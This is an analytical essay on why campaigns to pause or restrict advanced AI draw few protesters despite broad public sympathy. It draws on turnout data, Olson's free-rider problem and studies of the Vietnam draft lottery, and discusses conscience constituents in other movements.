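# How campaigns to restrict AI mobilise people who bear no direct personal cost

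## The AI campaigns and the problem they face

Since 2023 a few organisations have campaigned to pause, ban or tightly limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the public shares their unease. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely US voters it surveyed in February 2026 wanted human oversight of AI systems. The Institute is one of the campaigners, and wanting oversight is weaker than wanting a halt, so the figure probably overstates support for what the campaigns demand. Still, very few of these people turn up to protest. The largest of the main AI marches of 2026, in London on 21 November, drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026). Police estimated that 300,000 joined a pro-Palestinian march there in November 2023, as Euronews' *300.000 Menschen bei propalästinensischer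 Großdemo in London* (2023) reported. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, AI marches have drawn a few hundred at most. *7 million took to the streets across United States for “No Kings” protests* (2025), from the activist outlet Peoples Dispatch, put the city's October 2025 march against President Trump's policies at 50,000.

Mobilisation turns sympathisers, who agree with a campaign's aim, into participants, who march, petition, lobby, strike or vote for it. AI campaigners face an unusual difficulty because the danger they warn of has so far done little or no harm to most of their audience. They face this difficulty whether or not a pause would be good policy.

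### What the campaigns demand

PauseAI, an international group that began in 2023, wants a global pause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, until researchers know how to build them safely. At a London march on 28 February 2026, it asked the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation, according to its press release (PauseAI, 2026). *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that the group's British branch also wants the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI.

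Stop the AI Race marches mostly in San Francisco and is led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. It began with a narrower request, asking the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same, according to Financial Express (2026). Laboratories would stop training more capable systems but keep existing ones in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. In November the group turned to heads of state, and its marchers asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes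 piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

The group's original demand was conditional because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may leave the danger roughly where it was. A company gives up much less by promising to stop only when all the others do. The campaign has a similar problem with its own supporters, but it has to coordinate many thousands of strangers, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen companies.

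Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the British group Pull the Plug in late 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its invitation to a march on 5 December 2026, the group called on the government to regulate AI and bring it under greater democratic oversight. Marchers also wanted a pause in data centre expansion, ETV Bharat reported. More than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK and Black Lives Matter UK, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Pull the Plug is a borderline case of what one could call a restraint campaign. It wants someone other than the companies to set limits on AI, but a halt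 to training frontier models is not its main demand.

Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, and it presses Congress for legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). For its national walkout on 20 October, it demanded that companies stop developing new AI until ordinary people have more say in how it is used, some of the wealth it creates and better safeguards against its dangers, the Florida television station WTXL reported. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners ranging from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race.

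Two other campaigns depend less on crowds. ControlAI mainly lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence and set binding rules for the most powerful systems. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, as did PauseAI, teachers' and actors' unions and religious groups. The Future of Life Institute collects signatures. Its autumn 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The statement is not addressed to anyone in particular, though only governments could enforce the prohibition.

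The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, later reported over 50,000. The most recent count, on the Future of Life Institute's website in the first half of 2026, was 134,015. The number is probably higher now, particularly after the burst of publicity about AI risk in September.

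### How many people came

Organisers, reporters and people in the crowd all gave attendance figures for the 2026 protests, but they did not always count the same thing. In London in February, Transformer estimated the crowd at its busiest, whereas Pull the Plug counted everyone who came during the day, including those at the discussion after the march. Other differences are harder to explain. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by a speaker at the San Francisco march of 21 March, suggests a somewhat smaller crowd than Trazzi announced. Reports of the July march differ by a factor of about two. For London on 21 November, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak wrote only of "hundreds".

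The two smallest turnouts were on working days, at a Thursday morning rally outside a software conference and at the October walkout, on a Tuesday. Torrez (2026) covered the rally for local television in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The latest protest outside Britain and America with a reported turnout was in Stockholm, according to Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar*.

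| Date in 2026 | Event | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
| 21 March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, in Financial Express |
| | | About 150 | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
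| 11 July | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About 400 | Financial Express |
| | | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| 17 September | San Francisco, "Stop the AI Race" rally | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | US walkout, Irreplaceable | More than 50 sites expected | WTXL |
| | San Francisco site only | About two dozen | KQED |
| 14 November | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About 150 | La Nación |
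| | Paris, same day of action | About 100 | Pause IA, in La Nación |
| 21 November | London, PauseAI UK | Roughly 1,000 | ETV Bharat |
| | | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |
| 5 December | London, Pull the Plug and partners | Hundreds | LaPresse |
| Early December | Stockholm | Several hundred | Omni |

The size of the walkout is the hardest of these to estimate, and the San Francisco count is a poor guide to the rest of the country. If each of 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, as San Francisco did, the national total would have been about 1,200. But some of the sites were college campuses, where joining a walkout takes much less effort than a trip across town, and two or three busy ones could have doubled that number.

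PauseAI's protests in London have grown. Two people came to the first one, in 2023, according to Foot. A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen, the February march about 300, and the November march perhaps 1,000. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew fewer people in November than in July, despite a wave of news in September about AI agents hacking companies and about researchers who thought AI might kill everyone. But the November protest ran in some 20 cities at once, and the movement's total turnout that day may well have been a record. In Britain, tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days of the September news. Even so, the contrast with San Francisco suggests that a surge of attention can increase sign-ups much faster than turnout at protests.

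Crowd counts are accurate enough for rough comparisons between marches held by the same organiser in the same city on the same sort of day. They are also accurate enough to show that other causes draw far larger crowds, since no plausible counting error turns 1,000 people into 300,000. But they are weak evidence of how many people agree with a campaign or whether politicians will listen to it, and they don't show why each person came. The February march in London included people who feared extinction, picture-book illustrators angry at companies for using their work, and many people worried about water and data centres, so it would be wrong to assume that all 300 marchers wanted a pause.

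A low turnout also doesn't show whether the people who stayed away didn't care enough or were never asked. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* supports the second explanation, because nearly everyone at the March protest seemed to have a personal connection to someone else there, and flyers brought in almost nobody. This is one speaker's impression of one event, but it is a reason not to treat low turnout as proof of indifference. Signatures, by contrast, can overstate commitment. Signing takes little effort and the signatures come from all over the world, so 134,015 of them don't show how many people would attend a protest in London.

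### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in large groups usually will not act together to pursue a shared interest, at least if each of them is rational and self-interested. Under what is known as the free-rider problem, each person benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped to bring it about, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

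Suppose a new regulation would be worth £1,000 to each of 10 million people, and one extra marcher raises the chance of getting it by one in 10 million. Marching costs £50, counting the train fare and the lost Saturday. The marcher's own expected gain is only a hundredth of a penny, so a self-interested person stays at home. But the marcher adds the same amount to everyone else's expected gain, which brings the total across all 10 million people to £1,000, twenty times the cost of marching. If they all reason selfishly, nobody marches and they are all worse off.

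Olson saw several ways around this. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort. A large organisation can compel people to contribute, as a union does when only members may hold a job. It can also offer what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who take part, such as the insurance or legal help a professional association might provide its members. Restraint campaigns have little to offer participants beyond good company. About fifty of the marchers sat in a park together after the March protest in San Francisco, but the prospect of such a gathering is probably not enough to bring out a stranger who has other plans.

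Preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case of Olson's problem. If a pause averted human extinction, the benefit could not be limited to the people who campaigned for it. It would also save people who had never heard of it and executives who had lobbied against it. The group that benefits is all of humanity, which is far too large for anyone to notice whether a given person helped. Success would also be hard to recognise, because a world in which the pause worked might look the same as one in which the danger was never real.

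Even enormous stakes do little to change the selfish calculation. Foot mentions a warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. To a person who values their own life at £2 million, a campaign that removed this risk entirely would be worth £200,000. With the same one-in-10-million effect on the outcome, that person's expected gain from marching is two pence, against a cost of £50. For somebody certain that AI would kill them, the gain would be 20 pence.

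Caring about other people changes this calculation. One marcher's contribution to averting extinction is worth £200,000 across the same 10 million people, so someone who gives a stranger's welfare one four-thousandth of the weight of their own would break even on the £50. In the regulation example, the weight needed was one-twentieth. Everyone gains from preventing a catastrophe, which leaves each person with too little selfish reason to campaign for it but makes the moral case unusually strong, at least in theory.

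These numbers are invented, and the effect of one marcher is the least certain of them. In a crowd of 300, each person may matter far more than one part in 10 million, or the whole march may achieve nothing. People also rarely do such sums before deciding whether to march. Olson doubted that the theory could explain much about philanthropic and religious lobbies, where members' motives are harder to identify. The free-rider problem cannot explain, on its own, why AI marches are small, because it applied just as much to the crowd that turned out in San Francisco in October 2025, which was more than a hundred times as large.

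### What counts as a personal cost

A person has a direct stake in a policy when it brings them a cost or benefit that they can expect to feel. For AI, the policy is usually to let development continue. Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who joined the July protests in San Francisco, lost his job soon after his employer started using AI tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). The company never told Glenn that AI was the reason, but he got that impression. The illustrators in London believed that AI was already replacing them.

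Protesting requires sacrifices from people whether or not AI has harmed them. One of the illustrators spent six hours making a flag, and Trazzi went without food. In Olson's terms, these sacrifices are the £50. They make participation less likely, whereas a personal cost from the policy might make it more likely. Saying that somebody "paid a price" for a cause blurs this distinction.

Other people in the campaigns believe they are at risk themselves. Yeni Şafak reported that Josh, a 24-year-old at the November march in London, said an AI smarter than all humans could endanger everyone on the planet. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has as large a stake as a person can have, but that belief doesn't reduce their wages now or get them conscripted. Whether an expected harm like this moves people the way a present one does is an empirical question, and much of the case for optimism or pessimism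 about the AI campaigns depends on the answer.

Sociologists use the term conscience constituents for supporters who give time or money to a cause without standing to gain personally from its success. A marcher who fears extinction does not strictly qualify, because success would save the marcher too. In practice the difference may be small. If marchers have only two pence worth of reason to march for their own survival, they must have other reasons, and speakers at these protests often talk about other people. Trazzi told the November crowd in San Francisco that he wanted his niece to have a future. At the March protest Will Fithian, a statistics professor, imagined telling his son, years later, about the adults who had come out so that he could grow up.

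A person can also bear several kinds of cost without being motivated by all of them. Glenn had lost a job and called AI's threat to jobs very real, but he told the Los Angeles Times that he worried more about civilisation and people's quality of living. A survey that recorded only his layoff would classify him as someone defending his livelihood.

Supporters of every mass cause are tempted to free ride, so some difference between causes must explain why only some of them draw large protests. The obvious candidate is a direct stake. Conscription offers the best test of this, because the state imposed a heavy burden on some young men and spared others who were otherwise much like them. If stakes matter less than expected, moral conviction might be enough, since there have been large movements whose members stood to gain nothing for themselves. An accident might also mobilise people by making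 a danger visible in a way that warnings cannot. The other conditions depend more on the campaigners: which harms they talk about, whether anyone asks sympathisers in person to come, and whether people who are already losing work or privacy to AI will march for a pause as well as for their own grievance. Even a campaign that manages all this can lose its protesters if politicians make just enough concessions to satisfy them.

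## What conscription did to opposition to war

Americans often credit the draft with creating the movement against the Vietnam War. The former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, for example, says that young men opposed that war much more vehemently than more recent wars, and that conscription was a big part of the reason. If so, a campaign whose supporters have nothing comparable at stake may struggle to grow very large.

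There is good evidence that the draft changed what men at risk of being drafted thought of the war. The evidence on whether it made anyone act is weaker, and the evidence on whether the protests would have stayed small without it is very weak.

### How the draft lottery worked

Until late 1969 the US government drafted the oldest eligible men first, and local boards handled the call-ups. More than 57 per cent of draft-eligible men legally avoided military service during the war, according to *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024), and draftees made up only about 2.2 million of the roughly 11 million draft-age Americans who served. Students could defer while they stayed in college, and fathers could defer too. In 1969 more than 4 million men had fatherhood deferments, over twice the number with student deferments.

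These ways of avoiding conscription make it hard to learn much by comparing men who served with men who didn't. Educated men were less likely to serve and more likely to vote, so a simple comparison could suggest that military service put people off politics even if it had no effect.

President Nixon's draft lottery happened to solve this problem. On 1 December 1969, on live television, officials drew 366 capsules from a glass container, one for each possible birthday. The first was 14 September, so eligible men born on that date between 1944 and 1950 would be called up first. Over the following year the government called men up in the order drawn, stopping at number 195. It held another lottery in 1970 for men born in 1951, stopping at number 125, and one in 1971 for men born in 1952, stopping at number 95.

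Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance sorted people into groups, much as a scientist would have. Men with low and high numbers should have been alike, on average, in their schooling, families and politics. If the groups later differed by more than luck could explain, the number was probably the cause. Some critics doubt that officials shuffled the capsules properly in 1969, but Green and Hyman-Metzger note in the supplement to their 2024 paper on the lottery that this seems to make no real difference to results about public opinion.

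A low number in the Vietnam draft lottery made a man more likely to be drafted but didn't guarantee it. *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* compared white men whose numbers the government called with those whose numbers it didn't. Among men born between 1950 and 1952, the first group was 17 percentage points more likely to have served. The gap was only about 2 points among men born between 1944 and 1949, many of whom had enlisted or obtained deferments before the lottery, and it could easily be due to chance.

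### What a low number did to opinions

*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) uses a survey of American high-school seniors from 1965, who were interviewed again in 1973, to compare men's politics before and after the lottery. Among the about 260 men analysed, those with low lottery numbers became more liberal and more opposed to the war, and were more likely to say they had voted for the antiwar Democrat George McGovern in 1972. A man's lottery number had a larger effect on his adult politics than the party he had favoured as a teenager. The political scientist John Sides noted in *Washington Monthly* that the movement towards the Democrats came from men who had previously leaned Republican.

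Erikson and Stoker tested whether military service explained the change and found that it did not. Living under the threat of being drafted seems to have been enough. At first glance, this is encouraging for the AI campaigns, because they also ask people to respond to something that has not happened yet.

But the effect appeared only among men bound for college, probably because of when the lottery began. Most members of the class of 1965 were about 22 at the first drawing. Those who had gone straight to work had already been exposed to the draft for four years, and by 1969 many had served or found some other way out. Those who had gone to college were just finishing, and graduation put them back in the pool of eligible men, as Stars and Stripes describes. For them the danger was new, and they could judge how serious it was from their lottery number, between 1 and 366. It is also possible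 that the draft affected both groups and that the sample of 260, split in two, was too small to show it.

Studies of male students give less consistent results, which Green and Hyman-Metzger summarise. After the 1971 lottery, William Notz, Barry Staw and Thomas Cook surveyed 493 male undergraduates at three Illinois universities and found that those with risky numbers were more likely to want a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam. After the 1969 lottery, the same researchers had found the reverse at Northwestern University, where men with safer numbers were keener on withdrawal. They also found that a risky number made no difference to whether a student signed an antiwar petition. Deferments may explain some of this. The 1969 lottery left them in place, as History Is Now Magazine's *The Draft Lottery in the Vietnam War and Its Impact on America* explains, so a second-year student with a low number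 could still put off being drafted for a couple of years. The government abolished many deferments over the next few years.

A survey of 141 students at the University of Virginia is even harder to interpret. Green and Hyman-Metzger list Charles Longino's 1973 analysis of it together with Daniel Bergan's from 2009, and report that men with safer draft numbers leaned towards withdrawal, though not by enough to rule out chance. Yet Margulies cites Bergan as evidence that conscription reduces support for war. The sample is too small to give either reading much weight. John Henderson's 2010 study of 571 men found signs that high draft risk made them more conservative and less politically active.

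Most of these studies are small. Erikson and Stoker's has the best design because it recorded the men's politics before the lottery. Together, the studies suggest that a risky lottery number turned men against the war if they had a real prospect of being called up, but had little or no effect on men who were protected from the draft in other ways.

The effect also wore off. Erikson and Stoker found that the difference in men's votes had disappeared by 1980, although those with low numbers still thought worse of the war when interviewed again in 1982 and 1997. Some of the men who had changed party in the early 1970s stayed with their new one. Larger studies have found no lasting effect. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, surveyed several hundred men between 2014 and 2016 and found no appreciable effect on a wide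 range of attitudes. In a large database of registered voters, they also found that men with low numbers were no more likely than others to vote or to register with a particular party.

These findings are compatible because Erikson and Stoker measured opinion in 1973, when the threat of being drafted was recent, while Green and colleagues measured it more than 40 years after the draft ended. A direct stake seems to change people's politics most while they have it. Supporters who join a campaign because an issue affects them directly may therefore leave once it no longer does.

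### From opinions to votes

Voting takes a little more effort than telling an interviewer that a war is wrong. Davenport (2015), in *Policy‐Induced Risk and Responsive Participation*, used the draft lottery to test whether the risk of a son being drafted made his parents more likely to vote.

Davenport used annual reports and voter checklists from 167 small New Hampshire towns to match men born between 1950 and 1952 to their parents. Registered voters with at least one son who had drawn a losing number in the draft lottery were more than four percentage points more likely to vote in the 1972 presidential election than parents whose sons were safe. *Sons Draft Risk Motivated Parents to Vote*, Davenport's later summary for the Midwest Political Science Association, gives a range of 2.5 to 4.5 points.

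The effect was about nine points in towns that had already lost somebody in the war. In towns that had not, it was two points, which is small enough to be chance. Davenport considered whether men in the bereaved towns had fewer deferments, which would have made a low lottery number more dangerous, but the data did not support that. A local death may instead have made the danger easier to imagine. But casualties, unlike lottery numbers, were not random, so the towns may have differed in other ways. For example, larger towns were more likely to have lost someone.

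One vote in New Hampshire had almost no chance of deciding who became president, whether or not the voter had a son at risk, so the risk probably did not bring parents to the polls through the selfish calculation that Olson described. It may have made them angry or frightened, or kept the war on their minds until polling day. If so, there is slightly more reason for hope for the AI campaigns, since people can become angry or frightened about things that will not harm them personally. But Davenport could not tell which candidate the extra voters chose, and some may have voted for Nixon because he was bringing the troops home.

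Members of Congress were in a different position, because a single vote in Congress can matter a good deal. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. Its main sample covers about 2,300 legislators and 140 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, compared with average support of 58 per cent.

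McGuirk and colleagues then looked at what happened when the sons grew too old for the draft. Legislators were 12.7 points more likely to support conscription a year after their youngest son aged out than a year before. Their opposition should have lasted if having a son at risk had taught them how much conscription hurts families in general. The age of a legislator's only daughter made no comparable difference.

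Legislators whose sons were exposed to the draft voted against the hawks on draft measures, but were no less hawkish on other measures. They wanted their sons kept out of the war, but were about as willing as before to let it continue. This is clear evidence that a personal cost can change political behaviour, though the change can be narrow. Someone who joins an AI campaign to protect their job might likewise settle for protection of that job.

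### The case that personal stakes matter little

For most of the past 50 years, political psychologists have generally thought that self-interest explains little of people's political views. *Self-Interest and Civilians' Attitudes Toward the Vietnam War* (1978), by Richard Lau, Thad Brown and David Sears, tested this by comparing Americans who had relatives or close friends serving in the war with those who did not. The two groups' views of the war hardly differed. Broader political loyalties, such as ideology and feelings about communism, predicted those views much better.

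Later work found the same pattern on other subjects. In a 1990 review, Sears and Carolyn Funk concluded that self-interest usually has weak effects on political opinions. White parents whose children faced compulsory busing to integrated schools were not much more opposed to it than other white people. People without health insurance were only slightly more in favour of a national health scheme. On this view, losing work to AI may have little effect on whether someone wants a pause, and people who have lost nothing may want one badly.

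Davenport responds to the Vietnam result by pointing out that less educated men were more likely to serve, and that education also affects political attitudes and behaviour. Comparing families with and without a serving relative therefore mixes several influences. The lottery separates them, which is a strong reason to prefer the lottery studies on this question. Having a brother already in Vietnam is also a different stake from having a son who might be sent. A serving man's family may want him home, but may also want to believe that he is risking his life for something worthwhile.

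The reply doesn't explain away the other cases, and Sears and Funk themselves thought self-interest could matter when the stakes were large, clear and immediate. Californian homeowners facing steep property taxes were more likely to back the state's tax revolt of 1978, and smokers are much more hostile than non-smokers to cigarette taxes. The draft fits this description well, so Erikson and Stoker's results need not conflict with the general rule. This reasoning risks being circular, because one can always decide after the fact that a stake was large and clear enough. But in all these exceptions, people could tell how much they would lose from a specific measure and when.

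Survey experiments offer another test, with the advantage that researchers can describe the same war with and without a draft. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found that Americans were less likely to support a war if it would involve conscription, which they attributed to self-interest. According to Margulies, the drop was clearest among people likely to be drafted and their parents.

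*Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (Kriner and Shen, 2016) reports a result that self-interest explains less easily. In a February 2011 experiment, Kriner and Shen asked Americans about sending troops to defend South Korea against an invasion from the North. The prospect of a draft reduced support among Democrats, but not detectably among Republicans, whose children would presumably have been just as liable to serve. Telling Democrats that the draft would spread the burden more equally restored some of their support. In a second experiment, in July 2014, the troops were to overthrow a regime behind a deadly attack on an American base. According to Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*, the draft reduced support in both parties this time, but again only Democrats responded to being told it would be fairer.

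Fear for oneself may not fully explain why conscription reduces support for war. People may also object to other people's children having to go. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) compared support for war under a volunteer force, under conscription, and under a call-up of the reserves, the part-time soldiers whom the government can mobilise in an emergency. Conscription reduced support. Calling up the reserves did not, although it too would have disrupted many lives. People who expected more casualties were less supportive, but those who expected a personal cost were no less supportive than others.

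One plausible explanation is that people object to compulsion, and conscripts, unlike reservists, did not volunteer. Some of the opposition to the draft that looks like self-interest may therefore have been a moral objection to forcing anyone to fight. AI campaigners could appeal to a similar feeling, since the companies have not asked the public's permission to take the risks the campaigners describe.

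The personal cost in the experiments was imaginary, because the United States has drafted nobody since 1973 and most adults are too old to be conscripted anyway. A 50-year-old considering a hypothetical draft in an online survey is in a very different position from a 22-year-old watching the draft lottery on television for his birthday. The lottery is therefore better evidence of what a real cost does than the experiments are.

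### Who marched, and when

The lottery results that Green and Hyman-Metzger list cover opinions, party loyalties and votes, but not marching. The closest measure to protest is the petition at Northwestern, where draft risk made no difference. The only other evidence on whether conscription led people to protest is the timing of the protests and the sort of people who took part, and both are weak.

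The annual draft figures below come from *Vietnam War draft*, an online encyclopedia entry.

| Year | Men drafted | Some major protests |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 230,991 | First large march on Washington, April |
| 1966 | 382,010 | Scattered local marches and campus sit-ins |
| 1967 | 228,263 | New York, April; the Pentagon, October |
| 1968 | 296,406 | Democratic convention in Chicago, August |
| 1969 | 283,586 | The Moratorium, a nationwide day of protest, October; Washington, November |
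| 1970 | 162,746 | Campus strikes, May |
| 1971 | 94,092 | Washington, April and May |
| 1972 | 49,514 | Protests against the renewed bombing of North Vietnam, spring |
| 1973 | 646 | March at Nixon's second inauguration, January |

The army drafted the most men in 1966, and the biggest protests came three to five years later. When hundreds of thousands marched in Washington in April 1971, the draft was taking men at about a quarter of its peak rate. So the size of the protests did not simply follow the number of men at risk. The draft lottery can't have started the movement, because the Moratorium took place on 15 October 1969, almost seven weeks before the first draw.

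Nixon hoped that the draft lottery would calm the campuses, according to Noah Frank's historical account for Dickinson College. The lottery limited each man's exposure to the draft to a single year and let those with high numbers stop worrying. But the largest student strike in American history took place in the spring of 1970, after US troops invaded Cambodia and National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University. If fear of the draft had been the movement's main motive, that spring should have been quieter than the previous autumn.

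Someone who believes the draft mattered most can answer some of this. The number drafted in a year is a poor measure of fear, because millions more men were waiting to find out whether they would have to go, and casualties had been building since 1965. The protests did eventually shrink along with the draft, but so did the number of American soldiers in Vietnam and the number dying there. The last inductions and the American withdrawal both came within a few months of the peace agreement of January 1973. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much of the decline in protest was due to the end of the draft.

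Students are the hardest group to explain if people opposed the Vietnam War simply because they might be drafted. They were prominent in the movement from the start, yet male students were among the men least likely to go to Vietnam while they were enrolled. Women, who could not be drafted, marched too. By the end of the 1960s the movement also included veterans, whose service was over. Poorer men and black men were less likely to get deferments, so if exposure to the draft had been enough to make people protest, one would expect them to have dominated the marches. Most accounts of the movement do not describe it that way.

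A student deferment only postponed the threat of the draft, giving a young man four years to think about it among friends in the same position. Students also had free time to protest, and many had moral objections to the war. Howard Schuman argued in *Two Sources of Antiwar Sentiment in America* (1972) that opposition on campus was largely moral, whereas the wider public had grown tired of losing soldiers in a war that America was not winning. The student protests are therefore compatible with a delayed personal stake, moral conviction and free time. A survey that recorded marchers' draft status might have separated these explanations, but no good survey of this kind seems to exist.

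White and better-off men who drew low numbers in 1969 were more likely than similar men with high numbers to be in college the following year. A student who could avoid the draft by re-enrolling had less need to end the war, and re-enrolling took far less effort than organising a march. Margulies cites the historian Amy Rutenberg for a different view, that Americans had come to expect a way out of military service after years of easy exemptions, which made resistance to the draft more likely. Both views could be true of different people.

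The draft probably made the antiwar movement larger and angrier, but a substantial movement would probably have existed without it. Large crowds also protested against the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when there was no draft. The size of the draft's contribution is unknown and could plausibly range from modest to more than half.

It is also uncertain how much such burdens restrain governments. Atkinson et al. found that, before the draft lottery, death rates were 32 per cent higher in electorally uncompetitive counties than in competitive ones. After the lottery took away the government's ability to protect voters in competitive counties, casualties fell sharply and the gap closed. Politicians may have been responding to the fear that families would vote against them, whether or not anyone protested. But Nixon had begun withdrawing troops some months before the lottery, so casualties would probably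 have fallen anyway.

Margulies studied 177 countries between 1816 and 2011 and found no sign that conscription made governments less likely to start conflicts, and some signs that it made them more likely to. Governments may introduce conscription because they expect to fight, so this does not show that public opposition is useless. Margulies also points out that many countries conscript only a small share of their young men. Still, the result should discourage anyone who hopes that a widely felt burden will automatically produce restraint.

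### What made the draft such a strong stake

AI has already been compared to the Vietnam War, but mostly for reasons other than conscription. In May 2026, after students had booed at least three graduation speakers for mentioning AI, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus made the comparison in *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry's Vietnam?* (Marcus, 2026). He likened the industry's spending to the American war effort, which was enormously expensive, driven by arrogance and, in his view, achieved nothing. AI has achieved a good deal since then, so this part of the comparison is now weaker. Marcus also thought the backlash might be strong enough to change government policy. His essay does not discuss conscription, which is where the two cases differ most.

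The burden of the draft was personal, large, near, traceable to a government decision and removable by changing that decision. This list is an inference from the studies above. Nobody has tested the five features separately, and they always occurred together in the draft, so it is hard to say which mattered most or whether a campaign could mobilise people with only three of them.

The draft was personal because it picked out particular people. A man could find his birthday in the newspaper with a draft number next to it. McGuirk and colleagues found a difference between legislators with sons and legislators with daughters, though both groups presumably heard the same speeches and read the same casualty lists. Human extinction would also kill each person, but it doesn't single anyone out, and people find it easier to leave a problem to others when everyone shares it.

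The AI campaigns probably do not lack a large enough danger to warn about. If a low draft number made a man 17 percentage points more likely to serve, 30 per cent of those who served went to Vietnam, and about 2 per cent of those who went there died, then the number added roughly one chance in 1,000 of being killed. This estimate is crude, since draftees faced more danger than the average serviceman and the fighting was winding down by the time many of them arrived. But it is about a hundredth of the 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade that some AI campaigners warn about. The draft also brought other burdens, such as up to two years in uniform and an interrupted career, which were much more likely than death. Even so, people do not respond to dangers in proportion to their expected size. Most people also find it much easier to believe in a war they see on the evening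 news than in a catastrophe with no precedent.

The nearness of the danger seems to matter more. A man with a low draft lottery number could expect to be called up within about a year, and the effect on parents was largest in towns where the war had already killed someone. Opinions gradually returned to what they had been as the threat of the draft receded, and legislators changed their votes within a year of a son becoming safe from it. AI campaigners can honestly say that the danger may be only a few years away, but they cannot tell anyone when it will arrive.

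People knew who had imposed the draft. Nixon signed the executive order for the lottery, officials drew the capsules on television, and some of the Republicans who got low numbers left Nixon's party. People harmed by AI have more trouble identifying who is responsible. Companies build the systems, and governments mostly allow them to. Job loss might be the nearest equivalent to a low draft number, but employers rarely announce that AI was the reason. Hunter Glenn, the copywriter who joined the July protests in San Francisco, had to guess whether it was.

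The government could also have lifted the threat at any time by ending the draft or the war, and every family with a son at risk would have noticed immediately. Campaigners against the draft therefore had a definite demand and would have known when they had won. A pause on frontier AI is just as definite a demand, but it would not give individuals the same immediate confirmation that they were safe.

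The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011), a comment on the draft studies by an opponent of both war and conscription, asked how to make people care about wars that didn't affect them personally. It quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that "a good cause seldom triumphs unless someone's interest is bound up with it." The draft tied people's interests to peace only loosely, because a government could spare them from being drafted without ending the war. A man who drew number 300 in the December 1969 lottery had little left to fear from the draft, but American troops fought in Vietnam for another three years.

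## Mass movements whose members had no direct stake

The draft studies show that being directly affected by a policy can change how people think and vote, but they do not show that a movement needs directly affected members. In the 1790s hundreds of thousands of Britons petitioned against the slave trade, and in June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York against the threat of nuclear war. Hardly anyone in either group could name a harm that the policy they opposed had already done them. Only the petitioners were conscience constituents in the strict sense, because they were acting for others, while the marchers were also trying to prevent their own deaths.

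### Giving time and money to other people's causes

Until the 1970s, most American sociologists thought that movements grew out of grievances, and that people were likelier to protest the worse they thought their group's situation was. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, thought grievances explained much less. Several studies had found little or no link between deprivation and protest. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that what varies is whether somebody organises and funds it. One of their examples is Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly. Old people needed money for medical care, but they formed groups to lobby for the scheme only once the bill was before Congress, and a body created by the trade union federation did the organising.

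Northern white liberals who supported the civil rights movement in the South are the standard example of conscience constituents. The explanation for such supporters is mostly about resources. People with money and free time to spare tend to be the least troubled by their own circumstances, so they spend some of both on other people's problems, while those with the worst grievances often have little to give. McCarthy and Zald therefore predicted that campaigning organisations would form wherever well-off sympathisers had resources, however poor the intended beneficiaries were. They accepted Olson's point that few people will contribute on their own initiative. But a pool of prosperous sympathisers gives an organiser the opportunity to build a group and ask them for money.

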